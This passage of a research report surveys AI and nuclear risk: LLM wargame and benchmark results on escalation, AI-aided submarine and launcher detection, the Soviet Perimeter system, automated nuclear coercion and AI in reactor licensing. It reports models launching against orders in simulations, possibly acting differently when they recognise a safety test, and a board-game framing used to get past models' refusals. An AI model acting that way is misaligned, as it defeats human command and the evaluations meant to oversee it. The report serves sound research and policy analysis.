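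Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action they chose, returning forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9 per cent of actions. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

### Tests of more recent models

The largest study so far is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) turned 151 written scenarios into 9,514 questions by changing the country and adding sentences about the danger. They asked each of eight models every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2.

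In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model had to choose between no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent, but it also chose no escalation most often, at 58 per cent.

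The models often gave inconsistent answers. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. The average share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31 per cent when a model advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Real differences in doctrine may explain some of this gap.

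A smaller experiment produced much higher rates of nuclear use. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models for the last move in a board game where a nuclear power faced an opponent that could not retaliate, and launching always won. The experiment varied whether the nuclear power was losing, level or already winning, and gave the prompt in four languages, with 30 runs of each combination.

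GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in at least 83 per cent of runs whatever the situation or language. With English prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of runs when it was losing and never otherwise. When it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs with English prompts and none with Japanese prompts. In a further test of that situation, all with the same English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. A government that tests a model in one language may therefore not learn how it would advise in another.

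Some models have also launched against orders in simulations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which this happened and stronger reasoning did not reduce the danger.

Headlines about these experiments tend to merge nuclear strikes, nuclear threats and ordinary military force. The next table separates them. Its percentages measure different things, so the rows are not directly comparable.

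| Study | Nuclear use | Nuclear threats | Conventional force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues, excluding GPT-4-Base | 0–0.21% of actions | No separate figure | Up to 4.8% of actions were violent but not nuclear |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Not available to players | Not available to players | Models and experts both often chose aggressive actions |
| Payne | Up to 95% of games | Nuclear threats or alerts in every game | Available at 11 rungs, from diplomatic pressure to all-out conventional war |
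| Touchent | 0–100% of runs, depending on model, situation and language | No separate figure | Available, but no separate figure |
| Jensen and colleagues | Under 2% of answers | 8–22% of answers | Used in up to 26% of answers |

### How much the games explain

Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2, and how reckless it looked evidently depended on the test. It launched in at least 93 per cent of Touchent's runs, reached tactical nuclear use or higher in 64 per cent of its appearances in Payne's games, and chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study.

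Part of the gap arises because a longer game gives a player more chances to use a nuclear weapon, and one use is enough for the game to count as nuclear. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn, independent of earlier turns, would use a nuclear weapon at least once in about 26 per cent of 16-turn games. Payne found a far higher rate, so the rules and prompts must account for much of the rest of the gap.

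Payne's rules rewarded escalation. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had chosen the higher rung on the escalation ladder, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities earned their full value only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. A model that made concessions to an aggressive opponent would lose territory, which may be why none did. Touchent went further and deliberately made launching the winning move.

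In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) tested the effect of objectives more directly. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute and let them set their own goals. The crisis ended without war, even when one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons. When that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson made only a few runs of each version, and their players also described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, so the study cannot show which difference from Payne's game mattered most.

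The rival explanation is that models learn to escalate from their training text. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that this text contains much about coercion and deterrence and relatively little about de-escalation. Rivera and colleagues had suggested something similar. Both explanations may be partly right. The objective strongly affects the result, but Touchent's models behaved very differently under identical rules, and the countries in Rivera and colleagues' game kept building up their forces even though disarmament brought benefits such as political stability.

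The prompts shaped the results, and they could do the same in military use, since a real planning staff also writes prompts, sets objectives and imposes deadlines. In a crisis, officers would probably describe the situation in grave terms. In the benchmark, adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased DeepSeek's rate of nuclear threats and use by 8.3 percentage points. The same sentences significantly affected only two of the other seven models.

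Models may also behave differently because they recognise that they are in a game, something human players know too. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real consequences, but the models may have recognised the simulation from country names like Red and Purple. Nobody knows which way this would distort the results. A model might launch more readily because the victims are imaginary, or less readily because it recognises a safety test.

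Wargames with human players can also end in nuclear war. The American wargame Proud Prophet, played in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that left the world in ruins, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025). The outcome shocked the participants and helped turn American policy away from the idea that leaders could control a nuclear war once it began.

Direct comparisons between models and people are mixed. Payne describes the models in Lamparth and colleagues' game as significantly more aggressive than the experts, but this is too strong. Before the researchers added simulated discussions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the human teams, and the discussions brought them closer to the human level. After a de-escalatory first move, human teams still had a 65 per cent chance of making an aggressive second move, compared with between 73 and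 86 per cent for the models.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four crisis simulations. The models chose much as people did in the first round and differed more in later ones, but their explanations stressed stability and cooperation. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on simulations in which the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining, and nuclear use was usually limited. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play their games, so their results cannot show that models are more dangerous than human leaders.

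Restraint can also be risky. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, compared an American security council run by AI with one run by people in the same Taiwan crisis. The AI council tried to minimize confrontation, and the people playing China moved more aggressively against it. Similarly, in Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2's opponents learned that it would hold back, and it lost every game against another model. Training a model always to recommend the mildest option would therefore not make its advice safe.

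### From choosing to advising

No government has said that it would let a chatbot choose whether to use nuclear weapons. Payne writes that nobody proposes it, and Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) opposes it outright. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether a machine would start a war by itself. They are more useful for judging the advice that officers might receive, and for that purpose the models' frequent nuclear threats and inconsistent answers matter more than their rare decisions to strike.

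Inconsistent advice is easy to miss. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in a fifth of its answers to a question. An officer who asks once has an 80 per cent chance of getting a different answer, and one who asks five times still has a 33 per cent chance of never seeing that recommendation. Staff would need to repeat each question many times, reword it and change the order of the options, then show the president the spread of answers. They could do this only during peacetime planning or a slow crisis.

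Planners also want models to play the enemy, to test how a rival might react. In November 2025 the same institute at George Mason University ran a game in which defence attachés from NATO countries faced an AI adversary (National Security Institute, *Playing the Adversary*, 2026). This use is risky because a model may behave differently depending on which country it plays. For *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (2026), an informal test of newer models, Fitoussi gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same imaginary choice about a conventional strike and swapped only the names. The model struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China. Planners who used it to represent China might wrongly expect restraint. The larger model in the same family, Opus 5.5, did not show this pattern, so planners would have to check each model separately.

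A language model may also referee a wargame, deciding what happens after each move. In Rivera and colleagues' game, GPT-3.5 wrote the consequences of every country's actions, whichever model was playing. Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that a model in this role helps determine what counts as reality in the game, and that its rulings may cause escalation. He argues that no such wargame should inform planning or policy without a safety case, a documented, auditable argument that it is safe for that purpose. Until then, he would use open-ended wargames only to test the models.

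That would exclude some uses that look helpful. Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a sample of questions. The models did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and each time they proposed conditional cooperation. An assistant that suggests a conditional offer planners have left out could give a president more options without ranking them. Staff could judge the suggestion, and a poor one would waste only a little of their time.

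Researchers have largely not tested whether a model's advice would change officers' decisions. Jensen and colleagues want experts to answer the same scenarios, and researchers to study people and models working together. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), published in the CIA's journal, describes a suitable format in which wargame players do simulated intelligence work with AI assistants. Researchers could run a nuclear version in which one group of experienced officers sees a model's ranked options and another sees the same facts without the ranking, then compare how often each group chooses to threaten, strike or wait.

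## How AI can raise the risk of escalation between rival states

A crisis can also become more dangerous without any bad advice, because each government reacts to what it thinks the other side's technology can do. A government that fears for its weapons may move them, and its rival may mistake this for preparation to fire. Specialists call it inadvertent escalation when one side makes a conflict more violent without intending to.

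### Finding hidden weapons

A state can protect its second-strike force by hardening it or by hiding it. *AI and ISR*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on an argument by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that new technology is making hiding less reliable. To find a hidden launcher, analysts must pick a weak signal out of noise, which machine learning does well. Software can search radar images, underwater sounds and radio emissions continuously and look for matches between them.

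In peacetime, most nuclear weapons sit in silos, ports, airfields and garrisons whose locations a rival already knows. Only a handful of submarines at sea would be in unknown locations, according to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* A government that begins to doubt the safety of those submarines therefore has a reason to disperse its other weapons. Russia could do this by moving mobile launchers out of their garrisons, sending submarines to sea and loading bombers with nuclear weapons, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by Podvig. The chapter also warns that a rival may see these steps as a sign of willingness to strike.

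The rival can see the launchers leaving and knows they will soon be harder to find. If it intended to destroy them, it has to act before they disappear. Even if it did not, it may raise its own alert as a precaution. The first government may then worry about losing contact with its scattered forces and let local commanders decide when to fire. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025). Delegation gives more people the power to start a nuclear war. A leader who expects the enemy to find the scattered weapons anyway also has a reason to fire them first.

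Software can increase fear of a first strike even when it doesn't track weapons. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz write that Soviet officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. They say the resulting bias contributed to the scare of 1983, when Moscow raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

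### How much an attacker would have to find

To disarm a rival, an attacker has to destroy nearly every weapon at about the same time. If each launcher has the same chance p of being found and destroyed, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all n launchers is pⁿ. The figures below are invented.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 10 | Chance that none of 10 survives | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives |
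|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 35% | 10 | Under 0.01% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% | 1 | 37% |

A state with few nuclear weapons has reason to worry about the survival of its force long before a state with many does. Even a large force might be in danger if many launchers could be exposed at once, for example if an enemy broke into the network that tracks them all.

Podvig cites a document suggesting that Soviet planners expected only about 15 per cent of their mobile missile launchers to survive an attack, but thought that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. He argues that because Soviet forces existed to retaliate, their commanders did not feel they had to launch their weapons before an attack could destroy them.

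The evidence on submarines is mostly reassuring. Radio waves and light do not travel far through water, and the Hoover Institution explains that underwater sensors can hear a submarine only at short range. The easiest way to track one is to follow it from its home port. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar (listening for the sounds a submarine makes) would improve detection, and only gradually. He considers a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades highly unlikely. Stefanick (2025) expects protection for these submarines to improve faster than detection, partly because a navy can use the same technologies to guard its own boats.

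According to Asia Times, articles in China have said that an AI detection system could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, of RUSI, replied that this would require several layers of connected sensors and, presumably, much data on how the target submarines sound. China is building such layers, in a network that Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe as running from the seabed to space. Erickson (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, calls China's submarine hunting "uneven but improving", and much more limited beyond the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan to the Philippines and Borneo. American missile submarines can stay far outside that line and still reach their targets, so the network is a greater danger to the attack submarines that would defend Taiwan.

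Past success at tracking submarines is a reason not to dismiss the danger. The Hoover Institution says that American submarines pushed into the Arctic during the Cold War and put the Soviet second-strike force at risk without modern AI. Noisy submarines with few routes to the open sea may be vulnerable even if American and British ones are not.

Mobile launchers on land are easier to see but still hard to destroy. In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led aircraft flew about 1,500 strikes against Iraqi Scud missiles and related targets but were not confirmed to have destroyed a single mobile launcher. Surveillance has improved greatly since then, and *AI and ISR* reports a claim that a moderately sized group of radar satellites could watch most likely deployment areas almost continuously. But watching an area is easier than following every vehicle in it through forests, tunnels and towns full of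 lorries and decoys. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres during a half-hour missile flight, so the attacker would have to keep updating the missile's target in flight or fire from much closer.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead in AI could still overturn mutual deterrence. Sanchez's forecast spans decades, and AI has recently solved problems that experts expected to stay open much longer. The physical obstacles are different, though, because better software cannot recover a sound that never reached the sensor, and a navy needs years to install sensors across an ocean.

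Governments may also fear AI capabilities that do not yet exist. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that both technological progress and beliefs about it affect the risks governments will take with nuclear AI. A leader who wrongly believes that the country's submarines are exposed will disperse its other weapons as quickly as one who is right.

A government can interrupt this sequence most easily before it disperses anything. It could keep enough submarines at sea in peacetime that it doesn't need to make a sudden move in a crisis, or warn its rival that a dispersal is defensive. Better surveillance can also help, because a government that can see its rival's launchers still in their garrisons and its bombers unarmed has good evidence that no attack is coming. According to a second article in Asia Times, transparency at sea could similarly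 reduce the incentive for a surprise attack, or it could start a race to restore secrecy. Which effect is stronger depends on how precise the surveillance is. Pictures that show whether launchers have left their bases can reassure both sides, but continuous tracking of each launcher after it leaves would also help an attacker.

### Conventional strikes on shared systems

A conventional war can reach nuclear forces because conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment. American warning satellites detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead, so an attacker hunting conventional missiles might destroy nuclear ones. An air base that hosts conventional fighter jets may stand near a nuclear headquarters.

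If an attacker destroys a radar because it guides air defences, the defender also loses a sensor that would have given warning of a nuclear attack, and has to ask whether such an attack is next. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed the country to consider a nuclear first strike if an enemy attacked key parts of its early warning or command network. Podvig notes that in 2024 Russia added reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means" to its grounds for nuclear use. That wording can cover conventional aircraft and cruise missiles. The research organisation RAND lists a conventional conflict near Russia as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war.

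The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the closest recent example of escalation between two nuclear powers. On 10 May India struck several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the division that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the arsenal, but the defence minister then said no meeting had taken place. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the armed forces had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile approaching Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. He was defending his government's account of the crisis, and nobody outside the government can check the figure.

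Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association warns that autonomous weapons with AI-aided targeting could hit nuclear-related infrastructure and prompt nuclear retaliation, and writes that India "launched such an attack" in 2025. Both the target and the role of AI are in dispute. Kimball gives no evidence that AI chose the target or guided the weapon. India said it had attacked military airfields. It denied hitting the Kirana Hills, where many people suspect that Pakistan stores nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no release of radiation from any Pakistani nuclear facility. One of the airbases India struck, Nur Khan, is near the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Whether the base counts as nuclear infrastructure depends on how much importance one gives to that proximity.

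The Indian army later said it had used AI tools during the fighting to combine sensor data and assess threats. Pakistan's defence minister has said that India used autonomous weapons. Neither statement connects AI to the strike on Nur Khan. The episode supports the fear about shared locations and short warning, but planners could have chosen the same target without AI.

Ukraine's attacks on Russia are a clearer case of strikes on nuclear forces themselves. A drone damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones hit strategic bombers at several airfields. Ukraine's security service said drones in the second operation could switch to AI guidance if they lost their signal. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response, although its doctrine covered such attacks. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had no reason to see the strikes as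 the start of a Ukrainian nuclear attack. They might have judged the same damage differently if American aircraft had caused it.

AI increases the danger of accidentally striking a target with a nuclear connection, mainly by making strikes faster and more numerous. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence and operations, with nuclear uses "taking a back seat". The Pentagon used such tools in the war with Iran, which opened at a pace of roughly 1,000 targets a day. If planners working at that pace overlooked a nuclear connection in one target out of 500, they would strike two such targets every day. Iran, unlike a nuclear-armed rival, could not have answered a mistake with nuclear weapons.

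Cyber attacks on shared communications raise the same problem. *Out of the Loop* describes wargames that the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics. Many players who could break into an opponent's nuclear command network chose to do so. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups with this ability also launched a nuclear attack. A player who has disabled an opponent's command network may think a first strike will go unanswered, and the opponent may want to fire before losing contact with its missiles.

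Planners can interrupt the process when they approve targets. A senior officer could separately review every site with a possible nuclear role, and targeting software could withhold those sites until the review is complete. AI could help by searching old reports for nuclear connections that a hurried analyst would miss. Secrecy weakens this safeguard because a state that conceals which radars serve its nuclear forces cannot expect its enemy to avoid them. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear installations every year since 1992 under an agreement not to attack them, but the agreement was written for reactors, fuel plants and similar facilities and does not mention air bases or military headquarters.

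### What the Soviet Perimeter system did

A government afraid of losing its leaders and communications in a first strike may consider making retaliation automatic. The Soviet Union came closest to this with Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, which used sensors and fixed rules.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes Perimeter as a reserve communication channel. On receiving a command, its crew would launch special rockets that carried transmitters instead of warheads. The rockets would broadcast the launch order and codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, and missiles in silos could then fire without any action by their own crews. Before a command centre could order retaliation without the leader, three conditions had to hold:

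1. The leader had given permission in advance, probably at an early stage of the conflict.
2. Equipment confirmed that contact with the leader was lost.
3. Sensors had recorded nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

In the original plan, the leader could activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack. If no order to stop arrived within a set time, the rockets would launch automatically. The Soviet Union rejected this version because of the risk that nobody could stop the process. Podvig says Soviet documents from the 1980s also discuss switching on an automatic mode during a dangerous period and telling the adversary about it. The idea lacked support among the leaders, and the system never operated that way.

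Accounts of the Dead Hand still conflict. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), by Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, notes that some former Soviet officials said the system was investigated, and perhaps developed, but never put into service. Others describe a working system that passed authority to officers in a protected bunker. Podvig says nobody outside knows how much freedom those officers would have had to decide, but his evidence suggests that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

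Perimeter also had a stabilising purpose. Leaders who are sure that retaliation will follow even if they are killed have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, and an enemy gains less by killing them. The original plan would have let a leader activate the system, wait, and cancel if the alarm proved false. But a system can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and Podvig finds that Moscow did not try to explain its command procedures to Washington.

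A fully automatic version would give up much of this benefit. Podvig says Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate after a single nuclear explosion because they assumed it was an accident. A machine that had lost contact with them could not make that choice unless its designers had anticipated the situation. RAND lists a false indication from the Dead Hand as one of three routes to inadvertent war. In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an AI-based response system for the United States, although US submarines already provide much of the same assurance and leave the decision to people.

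### Automated threats as a means of coercion

A state can automate retaliation to defend itself. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) consider a state that instead uses automation to coerce others. A country that invades a neighbour might threaten a nuclear strike on anyone who intervenes. The threat is hard to believe if the other side can retaliate, since carrying it out would be close to suicide. But that prospect would not stop a computer unless someone had programmed it to take it into account. The argument extends the work of the strategist Thomas Schelling, who compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

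Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and that President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin kept control of the weapons, while in the other Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

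The table shows how the automated threat changed the answers, compared with the threat under Putin's control.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO defied the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher | Significantly higher | No difference: about 39% for both |
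| Support for defying the threat | Significantly lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 percentage points lower |
| Estimated chance of a launch by mistake | Over 13 percentage points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others. The text about the automated threat said that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. The researchers removed that phrase from the later experiments because a real system might well include an override. In those experiments, the effect on the public's willingness to back down was not statistically significant.

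The result for the MPs is the most important and the hardest to explain. The theory said automation would work by making a nuclear strike seem more likely, but the MPs became less willing to defy Russia without thinking a strike more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in control, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation. The MPs also saw both versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers were comparing, although research cited in the paper finds that this rarely distorts results.

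Making the nuclear threat explicit had a clear effect, separate from any effect of automation. *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that participants in the first experiment initially read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. The share who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35 per cent after this warning to 56 per cent after an explicit threat of either kind, while support for defying Russia fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Explicit threats also made people more willing to raise defence spending and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons, so a state that makes such threats may face a better-armed opponent later.

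A real government would find it harder to convince its enemies that it had automated its weapons. The participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on, but satellites cannot photograph software, and Russia could falsely claim to have such a system. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even an uncertain claim might frighten an opponent. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they call the possibility of such coercion worth taking seriously but do not recommend that any state attempt it.

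Automation also makes a failed threat much more dangerous. Between 42 and 47 per cent of the public in the first experiment still supported defying Russia. If NATO defied an ordinary threat, Putin could decide not to fire, but an automated system that worked as described would launch. It could also launch by mistake while NATO was complying. If, for illustration, the chance of a false detection were one in 10,000 each day, the chance of at least one in a 90-day crisis would be about 0.9 per cent.

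The threatening state could keep an override to interrupt the process, but an opponent who knew about it would have less reason to believe the threat. The threatened state has fewer opportunities to intervene, since it can negotiate with a leader but not with a program that is already running. Its best chance is before activation, when it can still persuade the leader that an automated system would endanger Russia too.

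## AI in nuclear power plants and their licensing

A weapon system that retaliates without waiting for a person could start a war by mistake, but automatic responses that don't need AI have protected nuclear power plants for decades. When temperature, pressure or power passes a fixed limit, a reactor's protection system stops the chain reaction, usually by inserting rods that absorb neutrons. In many designs, the system only has to cut the current to the magnets that hold the rods, and gravity pulls them into the core.

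Plant operators also have a safe option if they suspect a fault. They can shut the reactor down, and if the alarm was false, the company loses some electricity sales. A president who doubts a missile warning has no option with such minor consequences.

Engineers put several barriers between the fuel and the public, an approach called defence in depth. The fuel sits in sealed metal tubes inside a thick steel vessel, and most plants enclose the vessel in a strong containment building. Operators also usually have longer to react. Fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and can melt if cooling fails, but at Three Mile Island in 1979 serious core damage began only about two hours after the reactor shut down. At Chernobyl in 1986 the reactor surged out of control within seconds, but its design was badly flawed and its operators had switched off several safety systems.

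A faulty AI tool would therefore be most dangerous if it weakened several protections long before an emergency, through a mistake in the design, the maintenance schedule or the operating procedures.

### From document search to reactor control

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, sorts uses of AI by how seriously a failure could affect safety or security and by how much the system does without people. Where a failure could be serious, much depends on whether someone has time to check the output before anyone acts on it. The last column of the table is an inference from how people would use each tool.

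| Use | Example | Status | Time to check the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | NIVA, Nuclearn | Working products | Usually hours or days |
| Drafting licence applications | Gordian | Tested on one chapter | Weeks |
| Forecasts for maintenance and fuel | ThermalLimits.ai | Developed with two plant operators | Days |
| Advice to operators | PRO-AID | Developed at a national laboratory | Minutes to hours |
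| Reactor control | PROMETHEUS, ADANES | Planned | Possibly seconds |

AI document search has spread quickly. IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that nearly all 94 American reactors had received an offer that year to bring AI into their operations, and that most had accepted, according to extracts in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The main products help staff find documents and complete paperwork. IEEE Spectrum noted that they stay well away from running the plant, so the word "operations" is misleading here.

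One of them is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which the Californian company Atomic Canyon released to all American plants in August after a six-month pilot. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes two parts, one that answers questions using regulations and industry standards and another that finds past events at other plants that resemble a current problem. Answers come with citations that staff can check, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Nuclearn, a rival, says it works with more than 65 American partners.

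These tools could still affect safety indirectly. Atomic Canyon also sells Neutron, which connects to a plant's own procedures, maintenance history and licensing records. In 2024 the company announced Neutron's first installation, at Diablo Canyon in California. It is also developing a troubleshooting assistant. An engineer who relies on a wrong answer from any of these tools could repeat the error in work on the plant.

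Even software for equipment outside the reactor can add to the risk. The three regulators describe an imaginary AI system that recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, each stop can force the reactor to shut down, and the protection system has to work more often:

expected protection failures per year = emergency shutdowns per year × chance of failure at each one

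If the tool doubled the number of emergency shutdowns, it would double the expected failures without touching the protection system.

Other tools deal more directly with the reactor's operation. ThermalLimits.ai forecasts how near the fuel in a boiling water reactor will come to its heat limits. PRO-AID, from Argonne National Laboratory, monitors a plant in real time and uses language models to explain possible faults to staff, according to Human Progress' *Nuclear Power Is Back and Now AI Can Help Manage the Reactors*. Operators could check a reported fault against their ordinary instruments.

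AI control of a reactor is still mostly a plan. Idaho National Laboratory and the chip company Nvidia want to demonstrate an autonomous, AI-driven reactor in a project called PROMETHEUS (POWER Magazine, *Nuclear Power Direct*, 2026). Microsoft is working with the Energy Department on AI for reactor control and licensing paperwork (Larson, *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, 2026). In September 2026, engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically, a first for the United States according to Patel's *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (2026). But automatic control can follow fixed rules, so the test is not evidence that AI can run a reactor.

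The Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a more ambitious plan, the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES), in Shanghai in July 2026. Zaremba (2026), in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*, describes ADANES as an AI system, but the name refers to its use of an accelerator. In a typical accelerator-driven design, the core cannot sustain a chain reaction alone, and a particle accelerator supplies the missing neutrons. Turning off the accelerator stops the reaction whatever the software does, although the fuel still needs cooling.

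The academy wants to build AI into this system in five layers: shared data, models of the physics, control of the equipment, coordination between AI agents, and "continuous evolution". The last layer may be the hardest to license. The three regulators warn that when a system changes in use, earlier tests of its performance can quickly become obsolete. China is developing a platform to test the design.

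People in the industry disagree about how far automation should go. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make operating decisions even in the long term, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026). But 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports that an Energy Department official showed a slide estimating less than 5 per cent "human intervention during normal operations" at future AI-controlled plants.

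### What regulators ask for

The regulators' 2024 joint paper mainly advises using the simplest technology that does the job, which may mean not using AI. The regulators think AI would be very hard to justify where failure would have very serious consequences. The paper is not a set of requirements or formal guidance, and each regulator will still make its own assessment.

They point out that no method exists to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. They propose making the rest of the system safe enough to tolerate a failure. If an AI program chose the speed of a pump, for example, a conventional controller could reject any speed outside a safe range, so a wrong choice would do little harm. This method does not transfer easily to missile warning, where a wrong verdict of either "attack" or "no attack" can be disastrous.

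The regulators also worry that the people supervising AI may trust it too much or too little. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and compare one instrument with another, so they usually notice when something is wrong. An opaque model gives them less to check. The regulators also see benefits. For example, a robot that handles hazardous material could reduce workers' radiation dose enough to outweigh a small risk of damaging the container.

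The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began reviewing its regulations and more than 500 guides in June 2023. In an October 2024 report, it judged them generally sufficient for AI, though some areas needed clarification. It is now working with French and German experts on software that sorts written reports of plant events, with people making the final judgement. The NRC has begun to call AI "super intelligence" on its website, although much of the work it lists there is ordinary text analysis and machine learning.

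The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency ran a more practical exercise. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that regulators, plant operators and technologists examined an imaginary AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. They thought it could detect problems earlier and improve safety margins. They also considered that a company might use it to justify running a plant closer to its limits, which could use up the extra margin, much as military planners could use up the minutes that AI saves. They concluded that an explanation from the AI is not enough for decisions with serious consequences. Fixed rules or a physics model could check its output, and the plant should keep its other barriers.

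The International Atomic Energy Agency has encouraged some civil uses of AI. In 2025 it gave an innovation award for AI to the power companies Constellation and Southern Nuclear and to the developer of ThermalLimits.ai, according to the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*. The agency's general safety principles, which date from 2006, aim to protect people and the environment from radiation, whatever technology a plant uses.

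### How a wrong summary could reach a reactor

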